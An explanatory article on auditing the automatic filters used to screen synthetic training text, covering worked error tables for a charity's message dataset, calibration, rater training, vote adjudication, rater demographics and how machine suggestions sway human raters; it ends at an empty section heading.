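# How Human Raters Check Automatic Filters on Synthetic Text

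## How generated text is filtered and checked by people

Developers of AI systems often use one language model to write text for training or testing another. This text, called synthetic data, costs little, and a team can generate as much as it likes on subjects where real examples are scarce or private. It also has faults, including insults, stereotypes and sentences that do not fit the label the team asked for. A large batch contains more text than anyone will read, so teams commonly use a second program, called a filter, to keep or reject each item before it enters the finished dataset. The filter may be a small classifier that scores each text or an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to give a verdict.

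Filters also make mistakes. To find out how many, a team asks people, called raters, to read some of the same items, then compares their judgments with the filter's. This comparison is called an audit of the filter.

### One batch, from prompt to decision

Suppose a housing charity wants a program that sorts incoming messages into complaints, requests for help and thank-you notes. It isn't allowed to train the program on real messages, so it prompts a language model to write 10,000 one-sentence messages. Each prompt specifies the label the message should fit, and the prompts call for senders and neighbours of many ages, religions and nationalities.

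The sentences then go through three automatic checks. A toxicity classifier scores each sentence between 0 and 1 and removes the 400 that score above 0.5. An LLM judge checks the remaining 9,600 for stereotypes and rejects 500. A second LLM judge compares each of the remaining 9,100 with its label and rejects 1,100 that do not fit, such as a sarcastic complaint labeled "thank-you note". The charity now has 8,000 kept sentences and 2,000 rejected ones.

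*CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library whose toxicity check starts with a classifier called Detoxify. By default, text that scores below 0.1 passes and text that scores above 0.5 fails. Only text in between goes to an optional LLM judge, which limits the cost of LLM calls. The check screens source material before generation, but the same arrangement would work on generated text. The library also saves every rejected item to a file with the reason for its rejection, so people can audit the rejections later.

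These checks mean little until the charity has written down what it is looking for. "Toxic" might mean obscene, hostile, or likely to drive people out of a conversation. An explicit definition of what a check should measure is called a construct, and text can fit one construct without fitting a similar one. For *SDARE-Bench*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated messages and dialogues that express stigma politely, to test whether language models notice it. They ran the items through five detectors of harmful content and discarded only 67, each flagged by at least one detector. They had designed the items to avoid overt cues, so this small number is a poor guide to ordinary batches. Still, every stigmatising item in the finished set of 2,526, including the stereotypes, had passed all five detectors, so a toxicity check can't replace a stereotype check.

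Now the people come in. The charity draws an audit sample of 500 sentences at random from all 10,000, rejected ones included. Three raters read each sentence under written guidelines, without seeing what the filter decided. Where they disagree, some rule has to turn three verdicts into one decision. This step is adjudication, here by majority vote, and its result is the reference label against which the charity scores the filter. To keep to one table, count a sentence as bad if the raters find any of the three faults in it:

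| | Raters: bad | Raters: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter rejects | 60 (correct rejections) | 40 (false rejections) | 100 |
| Filter keeps | 30 (misses) | 370 (correctly kept) | 400 |
| Total | 90 | 410 | 500 |

Prevalence is the share of items that are bad by the reference label, here 90 in 500, or 18%. Precision is the share of rejected items that raters also call bad, here 60 in 100. Recall is the share of all bad items that the filter rejects, here 60 in 90, or 67%. Scaling up the sample, and ignoring sampling error, gives about 600 bad sentences among the 8,000 kept and about 800 fine ones among the 2,000 rejected.

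The filter and the raters agree on 430 sentences, or 86%, but a filter that kept everything would agree with the raters on 410. Measures such as kappa correct for the agreement expected by chance. A single agreement figure also doesn't show the direction of the errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) ran a range of models on the same set of roughly 1,400 texts, about half of them harmful. Gemma-2-9B was right on 83% and gpt-4.1-mini on 85%, but they tended to err in opposite directions. Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6% and missed 25%.

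The charity would do better to make a separate table for each check, because a sentence can be removed for the wrong reason. To do this, it must run all three checks on all 500 sentences. Otherwise, the label judge won't assess the sentences that the toxicity classifier removed.

It can then accept the filter, adjust it or replace it. Accepting it makes sense if 600 bad sentences among 8,000 do little harm to a message sorter. Adjusting it means moving a threshold or rewriting a judge's prompt, and requires a fresh audit sample, because a filter tuned on 500 sentences will tend to look better on those 500 than on the rest. A filter that leaves little to adjust may have to be replaced. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a moderation model that reasons before it answers and that put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. With the threshold set to limit false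 alarms to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, published enough counts to fill in the whole table for a real filter. Their items were pairs of conversations between a customer-service program and a simulated user. They had instructed the program to do better in one conversation than in the other, and the label recorded which. Two small language models then filtered the pairs in sequence, rejecting those where their verdict differed from the label. Three people judged each of 150 pairs drawn from the unfiltered set, and their majority vote served as the reference. By that vote, 88 of the 104 pairs the filter kept were correctly labelled, as were 22 of the 46 it rejected. Filtering therefore raised the share of correct labels from 73.3% to 84.6%. It caught 60% of the wrong labels (recall), but only 52% of the pairs it rejected were wrongly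 labelled (precision). The second model's contribution looks doubtful, since eight of the ten pairs it rejected were correctly labelled, though ten is a small sample. At about 2.4 cents per kept pair, losing correctly labelled pairs costs little, but it would matter if they differed in kind from the correctly labelled pairs that were kept.

Many reports give only part of the table. In *DKL* (2026), an LLM judge scored question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and the filter removed every pair that scored below 10. Its recall was about 71%, meaning it removed that share of the pairs that domain experts called ill-formed. The paper doesn't report precision, but its other figures allow a rough guess. The experts called 9 of 50 pairs from one book and 15 of 50 from another ill-formed, while the filter removed 26% and 32% of the pairs for those books. If the samples of 50 are typical, roughly a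 third to a half of the pairs it removed were well-formed.

### What practitioners reported doing

Audits as careful as the charity's may be unusual. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 practitioners and 10 specialists in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States, between May and August 2024. Some practitioners generated data by having a model paraphrase hand-picked examples or fill in templates. Others gave the model a persona and let it write more freely. They had less control than they had hoped. One asked for prompts reflecting a range of social identities and found that "all the responses were about tacos" because the instructions accidentally included a single example that mentioned Mexican food.

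That practitioner found the fault by scrolling through the output, and most validation worked this way. The interviewees called it "spot-checking" or "eyeballing" and admitted it was hard to keep consistent when different colleagues did it. A few ran small studies with experts such as doctors, or trained a model on a little of the data to see whether the data helped. One team treated items as high quality if the generating model's own confidence in them was above 90%, though it recognised that this was circular. Several interviewees could not say what "good" data would be, particularly where no real data existed for comparison. Companies also put volume first, and one practitioner said that "people just don't want to do [the validation] right now".

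A sample of 29 people, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common any of this is, and after two years the findings may be out of date. Some teams instead have people read everything. For SynthBias, a dataset presented in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025), crowd workers judged every sentence that passed a set of rule-based filters. Workers first had to score at least 80% on a qualification test. They then judged each sentence until at least four had answered with 75% agreement, or until ten had answered. This left 31,756 verified sentences. When people check every sentence, a team doesn't have to draw conclusions about a whole batch from a sample, as the charity did, but it loses much of the saving.

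### Two terms with more than one meaning

Researchers use "calibration" for three different activities. One is rater calibration, in which raters practice on shared items and discuss them until they apply the guidelines alike. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters separately scored the same five recordings, met to discuss their disagreements, and then scored the main batch. They never saw the automatic judge's scores.

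Calibration can also mean fitting the filter to human labels by choosing its model, threshold or prompt. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) uses a "calibration set" of 36 human-rated items as worked examples in a judge's prompt, then checks the judge on other items. Fong and colleagues used a "calibration subset" of 100 items to choose a model. Two psychologists rated the items on a scale from 0 to 2, and their ratings differed by 0.15 points on average. Llama-3.1-70B differed from the psychologists by 0.27 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.36, so the team chose Llama to rate the whole batch.

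Calibration in the statistician's sense concerns the score alone. A score is calibrated if, among all the verdicts that carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80% are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. A common way to correct miscalibrated scores is to divide the log-odds of every score by one constant, called the temperature. For example, a score of 0.98 has log-odds of about 3.9, and dividing by 4 lowers the score to 0.73. The verdict stays the same because the score is still above one half. Hu used this method to cut the calibration error of six models by factors of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any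 decisions. OLMo-2-7B, the model with the lowest calibration error in Hu's main ranking, still missed 54% of the harmful texts. Calibrating a filter therefore may not make it agree better with people.

One meaning of "fairness check" is a check for whether a sentence carries a stereotype. *FairPrism* (Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues, 2023) defines a stereotype as a widely held, overgeneralised view of a demographic group, favourable or not, and distinguishes mentioning one from endorsing it. In one of its examples, a writer wonders why anyone would tell women to stay in the kitchen. The sentence repeats a stereotype but arguably rejects it, and a filter based only on the words would remove it.

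The other kind of fairness check tests whether the filter treats texts about, or by, different groups alike. Two of the models in Hu's comparison flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents. Another let through a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. Fleisig and colleagues ran three classifiers on 5,000 generated texts. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were nearly equal at 0.58 to 0.60, but their accuracy differed widely by group. One was right on 78% of the texts that targeted transgender people and 54% of those that targeted gay people, while the "unbiased" version of Detoxify was right on 49% and 64%.

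The two checks can conflict. If the charity's filter rejected every sentence that mentioned a religion, the kept batch would contain no religious stereotypes, but the filter would be very unfair to religious senders.

### The inference behind an audit

Because the filter and the raters agreed well enough on the sample, the charity wants to conclude that the sentences the filter kept are fit to train on. This inference depends on four premises.

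1. The audited items represent the whole batch.
2. The human verdict is a sound reference.
3. The filter's errors are not concentrated where they matter.
4. What a rater can see in one item decides whether the data are fit for use.

A random sample is representative if the team draws it from all the items, including those the filter removed. *Dual Optimal* (2026) reports an audit of accepted items only, in which a human auditor found each type of fault in at most 2.3% of them. This fills in only the "keeps" row of the table. Filtering had removed 8.8% of the items, and the audit can't show how many of those were good.

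It is harder to establish whether the human verdict is right. In the same audit, an LLM judge reported more faults than the human on all nine criteria, which the paper attributes to an over-sensitive judge. That may be right, but a tired or lenient human would produce the same pattern. *MeditronFO* (2026) has a similar problem with synthetic medical data. A clinician accepted 50 items and rejected 10, while a screen built on a Gemini model caught nine of the 10 but also rejected 17 of the accepted 50. Those 17 are false rejections if the clinician was right, but there was no second reader to check the clinician's judgments. Even with several raters, the number of false rejections depends on the rule for combining their judgments. Fleisig and colleagues counted a text as harmful if any one of three raters did, and noted that one could require two. Under the stricter rule, fewer texts count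 as harmful, so some of the filter's correct rejections become false ones.

The table doesn't show which kinds of sentences the filter wrongly rejects. Suppose 25 of the charity's 500 audited sentences mention the sender's religion, and 12 of the 40 false rejections are among them. The filter has then wrongly removed about half of the sentences from which the sorter could have learned how these senders write, and a charity that serves them would want to know that.

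Raters are least able to catch faults that don't show in any single item. *DKL* gives an example from question-and-answer pairs about a passage on the risks of AI. The generator wrote several questions about a short-term risk and only one about a long-term risk, although the source documents gave such topics similar space. Each pair looks fine on its own, but the proportions were wrong, and models trained heavily on such pairs often answered questions about long-term risks with short-term ones, even when given the right passage.

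*When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that audit quality did not predict how useful synthetic training examples were when comparing methods of selecting them in low-resource African languages. The audit signals were automatic, such as an automated judge's assessment of whether a label was correct, so the result doesn't carry over directly to human raters. It is still a reason to test whether approved data is useful by training models on it.

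## Training raters and settling their disagreements

Every error rate in the charity's audit depends on its raters. If they wrongly pass an insulting sentence that the filter rejected, the charity will count a false rejection and may loosen a filter that was working. Before trusting the table of error rates, the charity would want to know whether the raters understood the task, how to combine their votes, whether other people would have voted differently, and whether any of the verdicts came from a machine.

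### From draft guidelines to drift checks

Training starts with written guidelines, and the first draft usually needs work. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) describes a study of reviewers' bias for or against the languages that papers deal with. Before full annotation, the raters spent a phase getting to know the material and looking for awkward cases. The team began with a one-sentence definition of bias and ended with four labels, including one for comments that need more context. The charity would also find awkward cases, such as "He's very polite for a teenager." Raters told only to mark stereotypes could disagree about whether this counts. The guidelines would settle it by telling them to mark any sentence that states or implies a trait of a whole group.

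Breaking a vague question into narrower ones also helps. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), raters of TikTok comments judged separately whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. When raters disagreed, the team could see which question they had answered differently.

That study started with eight raters and dropped two after a qualification round. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) chose 16 of 30 pre-screened students, trained them on 50 warm-up examples and checked their error rates. The students then corrected an automatically built test set, and could look up the right answers in the original research papers. A qualification test for toxicity raters has no such source, so a candidate's score measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key.

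Raters next calibrate by labelling the same practice items, and the team revises the guidelines between rounds. Gunturi, Mun and colleagues did this for *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026). They used real Reddit text, but their task was close to the charity's stereotype check. Over several rounds, three raters labelled 50 posts for whether they expressed a racial stereotype and 100 replies for whether they told a story that challenged one. The team used the disagreements to refine its codebook. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.73 for the posts and 0.64 for the replies, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

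The raters also found they couldn't label a reply accurately without the post it answered. A reply that repeats the phrase "lazy immigrants" may be rejecting it. If the raters in an audit have the conversation and the filter doesn't, some of the filter's apparent errors are due to missing information. Gunturi and colleagues also gave their LLM judge the original post and the codebook.

They then compared several models with the raters' majority vote and chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed with the majority on 88% of the posts and 86% of the replies. These figures may be slightly too high if they also used the same items to revise the codebook and pick the model.

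Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a more elaborate audit of synthetic data in *QUEST*. They had generated about 8,000 tasks for training research agents, which are programs that search the web and write up what they find. Each task came with a tree of scoring criteria, and tasks with checkable answers also came with a program that applied the criteria. The raters first labelled a small shared set to align their standards, and their agreement exceeded 95% on every criterion. Ten of them then inspected 100 tasks with checkable answers, and five inspected 100 open-ended ones. A single task could contain over 100 criteria and 2,000 lines of code, and inspecting it could take more than an hour.

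For each checkable task, the raters gave separate verdicts on the scoring tree, the question, the program and the final answer, so the team could locate the faults. One question omitted a constraint that its scoring tree contained. Two programs added constraints that their trees lacked, and one hard-coded criterion counted against both a tree and its program. Pass rates ranged from 96% to 100% across both kinds of task. A single verdict of "good task" or "bad task" would have produced a similar overall pass rate but given the team much less information for fixing the faults.

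The 95% agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two raters who each passed a random 98% of items would agree on about 96% of them. A practice set therefore needs plenty of faulty items. The project already had some from an earlier check of 50 scoring programs, in which four graduate students found six that misapplied their criteria and two that wouldn't run.

During the main work, teams often include hidden control items with known answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, mixed two of them into each rater's 20 items. For one of their two datasets, they picked controls on which 13 or 14 of 15 people in a pilot had agreed. Raters failed 11.6% of the checks. Controls chosen this way are easy, so they catch raters who aren't reading but miss those who read carefully and understand "toxic" differently.

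Controls could push raters towards conformity. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers who suppress their own judgment and guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. A charity that docks pay for failed controls should use only controls whose answers are clearly settled by its guidelines.

Raters can also drift, becoming stricter or more lenient over time. For *ToxiFrench* (2025), a dataset of French comments, the main rater relabelled 500 items and gave the same answer 97–98% of the time. A second rater agreed with the first on about 90%, so a rater can be very consistent and still interpret the guidelines differently from someone else. The main rater was also unsure about nearly a tenth of the comments. *ToxiFrench* treats 90% as a rough ceiling for any toxicity classifier on this data, but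 a classifier trained on one rater's labels could learn that rater's habits and score higher. Relabelling also can't reveal drift that a whole team shares. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* used a better check for shared drift, sending 400 random examples to new reviewers in each round.

Training sometimes fails to produce agreement. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), one of the paper's authors and a hired professional team each labelled 90 items from an astronomy pilot. Even with worked examples and an ordered decision procedure, their kappa was only 0.17. The paper recommends fewer labels, criteria phrased as checkable conditions, and a minimum level of human agreement that a team must reach before it scores any judge. That last rule seems right for filter audits too, because a practice round takes little work compared with auditing 500 sentences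 against labels that the next pair of raters wouldn't reproduce.

### One standard, or each rater's own view

Raters can disagree even when they are well trained. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guidelines a team might give its raters. Prescriptive guidelines set one standard, which raters apply whether or not they share it. Descriptive guidelines ask raters for their own views, as a survey does.

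To show the difference, they randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition to go by.

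| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters in the control group agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts divided their raters. A team that gives its raters a short definition is therefore probably collecting their opinions, even if it believes it has imposed a standard.

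Under a prescriptive standard, a split vote means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the team can fix either. Under descriptive instructions, a split may reflect a real difference of belief, which is what the team wanted to learn, or it may be a mistake, and the team can't tell which from the votes alone. Descriptive work also needs far more raters: Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs about each item takes dozens, if not hundreds. Three raters giving personal opinions are too few to represent that spread, and they aren't applying a shared standard either.

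One objection to prescriptive guidelines is that somebody has to choose the standard, and the people it affects may have no say. Röttger and colleagues accept this, and also that no guidelines cover every case, so raters still have to use some personal judgment. They answer that a written standard is at least visible, so people who dislike it can argue with it. They don't think prescribing a standard is better or worse in general than letting raters apply their own.

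Prescriptive guidelines seem to fit most filter audits better. The charity will keep or delete each sentence under some policy, and it wants to know whether the filter applies that policy correctly. A kappa of 0.78 would then show that raters can apply the policy consistently, but not that the policy is good. If the charity worries that real senders would feel insulted by the sorter's training data, it is asking about people's views and needs a descriptive study.

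### Five votes, one decision

Suppose the charity hires five raters, and one of the generated sentences reads: "Our new neighbours are Polish, so the repairs will be done by Friday." The filter rejected it as a stereotype. Three raters agree with the filter. Two think the sentence is harmless, perhaps because the neighbours might really be builders. The filter's result on this item depends on the adjudication rule:

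| Rule | Reference label | The filter's rejection counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Bad | Correct |
| Bad only if all five say so | Good | False rejection |
| Drop the item unless all five agree | None | Nothing |
| An expert decides | The expert's choice | Correct or false |
| Discussion to consensus | Whatever the five settle on | Correct or false |
| Keep all the votes | 60% bad | 0.6 correct, 0.4 false |

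Dataset creators usually settle disagreements between raters by majority vote. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found 48 that used a simple majority. For 27, the creators brought in extra raters from outside the original group. Eight used meetings to settle disagreements, and for nine, the creators discarded the items on which raters disagreed.

A 3–2 majority is weak evidence of what most raters would say. If 40% of all suitable raters would call the Polish sentence a stereotype, most of a random panel of five will still call it one about 32% of the time. The charity could ask more people about close votes, which costs less than hiring more raters for every item.

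Stricter thresholds make the result more stable for the items that pass, but they can greatly change how good the filter appears. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, human raters and GPT-4 each assigned themes to quotes from community discussions. From the same set of votes and labels, raters working unaided confirmed 40% of GPT-4's labels when three of five had to agree, 24% when four had to agree, and 8% when all five had to agree.

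Discarding the disputed items has the opposite effect. The charity's filter disagreed with its raters on 70 of 500 sentences, an agreement rate of 86%. Suppose the raters had disagreed with each other on 100 of the 500, and that those 100 included 40 of the 70 sentences where the filter disagreed with the raters. Without those 100 sentences, agreement would rise to 92.5%, but only because the charity had removed the hard sentences from the test.

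An expert is useful when raters disagree about how to apply the guidelines, which the expert may know better. When they disagree about whether a text is personally offensive, the expert adds one more opinion, and that opinion decides the outcome. Discussion can bring out facts that a vote would miss. Munir and colleagues cite research on conflict zones, where disagreement about hate speech can reach 71%. They think only deliberation among local experts can resolve it there. But a confident rater may pressure the others into agreeing. Saving the votes from before the discussion is easy and at least lets the charity see how many people changed their minds.

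Keeping all the votes preserves the most information, and Röttger and colleagues consider it a natural fit for descriptive guidelines. The charity still has to keep or delete the Polish sentence, so it will need a threshold. But it can report the audit both with all the votes and with the threshold applied. A filter whose errors mostly fall on items where the raters split 3–2 is much less worrying than one that errs where all five raters agree.

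Combining raters' votes also makes models look more human than they are. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the same model answers with the human majority and with individual raters, keeping the texts and codebooks fixed. The models' agreement with the majority was higher than their average agreement with individual raters by 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. A majority vote cancels out some of each rater's quirks, so it is easier to agree with.

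An unequal comparison weakens the common claim that a judge agrees with people better than people agree with each other. Gunturi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76 between Sonnet and the raters' majority on the stereotype posts, against 0.73 among the raters. Sonnet was compared with the majority, while each rater was compared with other individuals. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports the same pattern in an LLM judge's scores and gives averaging as the likely reason. A fairer test would also compare each rater with the majority of the others.

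### Who the raters are

Five other people might have voted differently on the Polish sentence, partly because they held different beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, so the scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation between raters. Conservative raters also found these posts less offensive (−0.37), and tended to find harmless posts in African American English more toxic. Raters' race mattered less on the anti-Black posts, which Black raters gave an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59.

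Fifteen hand-picked posts are a narrow basis for conclusions, so a second study used 571 posts with six raters each, which is closer to ordinary dataset work. Raters with higher racist-belief scores again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive.

Later work confirms that raters' identity and beliefs affect their labels, but makes the direction of the effect harder to predict. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters from outside the targeted group rated content about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about US elections, found that conservatives labelled posts as hate speech more often than others did, though the association was fairly weak (Cramér's V of 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1). This doesn't contradict Sap and colleagues, whose conservative raters judged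 anti-Black posts in particular. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked polarised toxicity and hate speech labels to raters' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examined, and found that gender was also a consistent factor.

No single correction, such as adding a fixed amount to outsiders' scores, can account for all this, but the charity can recruit some raters from the groups its senders belong to and record who rated what. *Web(er) of Hate* found that 78 datasets, more than half of those surveyed, report nothing about their raters' demographics.

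Munir and colleagues go further, arguing that teams manufacture "ground truth" in annotation and that majority voting discards minority views as noise. In their view, agreement scores make this worse, because the easiest way to raise kappa is to remove the people who disagree. They want teams to map the range of judgments instead of looking for one right answer. One tool they favour is jury learning, in which a model predicts how different kinds of people would vote and the team chooses the mix of people on the jury. In the work they cite, changing the jury altered 14% of toxicity verdicts. The charity's filter's decisions differed from its raters' labels on the same share of audited sentences, so a new panel could plausibly change the reference label as often as the filter departs from it.

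This is a serious problem for toxicity and stereotype checks, but a much smaller one for checking whether a message is a complaint or a thank-you note. Even for toxicity, 86% of the verdicts in that experiment stayed the same when the jury changed. Despite the critique, a filter audit still has to reach decisions. Munir and colleagues also had to decide which papers to include in their review, and they sensibly required two of three reviewers to agree and discussed disputes until they reached consensus. They show that the charity should treat its majority label as the verdict of a particular panel under a particular policy, and say who was on the panel.

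### When a model estimates a group's view

A few human raters may give a poor estimate of what a group thinks on average. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that a language model can sometimes do better. They used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the relevant group, and treated the group's average rating as the truth. Without seeing the ratings, models estimated, for example, what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

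The reason is mostly statistical. Suppose a share $p$ of a group would call a comment toxic. One member's yes-or-no vote is a very noisy estimate of $p$, with an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$, and averaging $k$ votes divides that error by $k$. A model's estimate has an error made up of its squared bias $\mu^2$ and its own variance $V$. The model is the better instrument when

$$\mu^2 + V < \frac{p(1-p)}{k}.$$

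With $p = 0.6$ and five raters, the right-hand side is 0.048, which a model can match while typically missing the true share by 22 percentage points. So a model can do as well as five raters without being very accurate, and the finding partly reflects how little information five votes provide. Adding more raters keeps improving the human average, but asking the same model again helps little because it gives nearly the same answer.

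Amin and colleagues don't propose replacing people with models. They expect models to do worse on very specific or rare groups, because the training data contain little about them, and they say human judgment remains essential where participation itself matters. Models also did worse in some cases when they reasoned before answering. Their explanation is that reasoning led the models to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what the group would say. They could measure the models' accuracy only because they had at least 50 human ratings per comment for comparison.

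If the filter being audited is itself an LLM judge, reference labels from a similar model may contain the same mistakes, and the audit would miss them. The charity might instead use a model's estimate to pick out sentences on which its small panel is likely to be unrepresentative, then ask more people about those.

### Raters who see the machine's answer

Human raters can lose their independence in the same way if they see the filter's verdict first. Schroeder and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 raters. Some worked unaided. Others saw themes GPT-4 suggested for each quote, as plain text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or already highlighted in the form. They could accept or ignore any suggestion.

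With the suggestions on screen, a majority of raters confirmed between 81% and 87% of GPT-4's labels, depending on the format, up from 40% unaided. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided raters' labels and 0.79 against the labels of raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose about as much when raters saw Llama's suggestions. For some themes, the number of quotes labeled changed a great deal. Unaided raters applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, while those who saw the plain-text suggestions applied it to 19.

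Raters who saw the suggestions took longer on average, though they also had an extra question to answer. They reported more confidence and failed the hidden control items about as often as other raters, so those checks didn't reveal a problem. The suggestions may have been right for some labels and helped raters notice themes they had missed, but an audit can't assume this because it is supposed to find out whether the model is right.

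Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, had the same people label comments about housing, first unaided and then by correcting a model's labels. Agreement rose sharply in the second round, and the distribution of labels shifted. The model's labels showed no similar shift, so differences between the two sets of comments probably didn't cause the change. Practice might explain some of the increase in agreement, because the unaided round always came first.

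The effect isn't universal. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, studied 18 people marking events in ambiguous videos over 180 sessions. Machine suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made the raters more consistent with one another, with no large shift away from the human consensus. Much of the task was deciding where an event starts and stops, and seeing the same suggestions may help raters agree on that. The study was also a small pilot, so it is not a sound basis for conclusions about toxicity labels.

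The design of the form also affects how many errors raters report. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, with the correct answers in plain view. Participants flagged fewer errors if they had to supply the right figure for each one. Those with a favourable attitude to AI missed more mistakes than sceptics did, and bonus pay had no consistent effect. An audit form that demands a written reason for "bad" and only a click for "good" will probably collect too many "goods".

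The charity hides the filter's verdicts from its raters, but they may still infer them from how the sentences are grouped. If the charity sends the rejected sentences as a separate batch, raters who know where the batch came from also know that the filter rejected everything in it. The tasks in the QUEST audit had all survived filtering, so any raters who knew this had reason to expect a pass. Mixing kept and rejected items in random order avoids this problem.

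*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a compromise for teams that want a model's help, in which raters commit to an answer before they see the model's. In a later re-annotation, an expert reviews a set of items chosen for disagreement. The model did catch things raters had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish doesn't look vegetarian. In an audit, though, this procedure is biased towards the model. If the question is yes or no and the expert reviews only the disagreements, every label the expert changes moves towards the model's answer, so measured agreement can only go up. The expert would also need to review a random sample of the agreements, without being told which items are which.

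### Other ways to lose independence

Crowd workers may use a language model without telling anyone. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used such models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. Nine of the survey's respondents said they had used AI to fill in part of it.

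These figures are for writing tasks. Workers may have less reason to cheat when choosing between "toxic" and "not toxic", because it takes so little effort, but cheating would also be harder to catch. Most of the signs the researchers relied on were features of the prose, such as a generic style or leftover formatting, which can't appear in a choice between two labels. Unusual speed is still a clue, but a worker who pastes each sentence into a chatbot may well be slower than an honest one.

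If some of the charity's raters are passing on a chatbot's answers and its filter is an LLM judge, the audit will make the filter look better than it is, because LLMs tend to agree with each other more than with people. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, while neither model scored above 0.47 against unaided people. In *Historical Backtesting*, every pair of models agreed more strongly than any pairing of a human with a model.

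Some teams rate the items themselves instead of hiring crowd workers. Authors know the guidelines thoroughly and have no financial reason to hurry. But they also know what result they hope for, and may have written the judge's prompt. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, four of the five people who validated the LLM judge were authors. Agreement between the authors and the one outsider was at least as high as agreement among the authors. This check is useful, and many papers don't offer one, but one outsider is too few to show much. Gunturi and colleagues' raters also included authors. Some of the paper's authors belong to the stereotyped groups in question, which is an advantage for that task. Where money allows, authors could write the guidelines and run the practice rounds, then leave the audit to people who don't know what result the authors want.

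Even good raters working independently aren't enough if the records don't show who gave each verdict. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) examined a private project that generated synthetic Japanese care reports and notes. To test error detection, the project's software planted 69 known errors in 47 notes. Someone then imported the list of planted errors into the system under a name meant for an LLM judge's findings. Reviewers looked at 22 of the notes, confirmed 22 of the listed errors, rejected 9 and added 79 that weren't on the list.

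A standard scoring program would report these counts as a precision of 22/31, or 0.71, and a recall of 22/101, or 0.218. The first figure is the share of reviewed planted errors that people accepted as errors, and the second is the share of all accepted or added errors that had been planted. Neither figure measures a judge's performance, because the available records contained no judge output for these notes. Only 3 of the 22 notes had a second reviewer, too few to tell whether another person would have added the same 79 errors.

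Chang and Zhu present this as proof that the mistake can happen but make no claim about how common it is. They recommend keeping four separate records: the planted errors, the detector's actual output, reviewers' verdicts on each listed item, and the errors reviewers found themselves. A team can report a detector's precision once reviewers have judged its stored findings. It can report recall only if reviewers have also searched for missed errors in a documented and reasonably complete way. The items must differ from those used to tune the detector's prompt, and the planted errors must stay hidden from the detector and the reviewers until both have finished.

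## Measuring agreement

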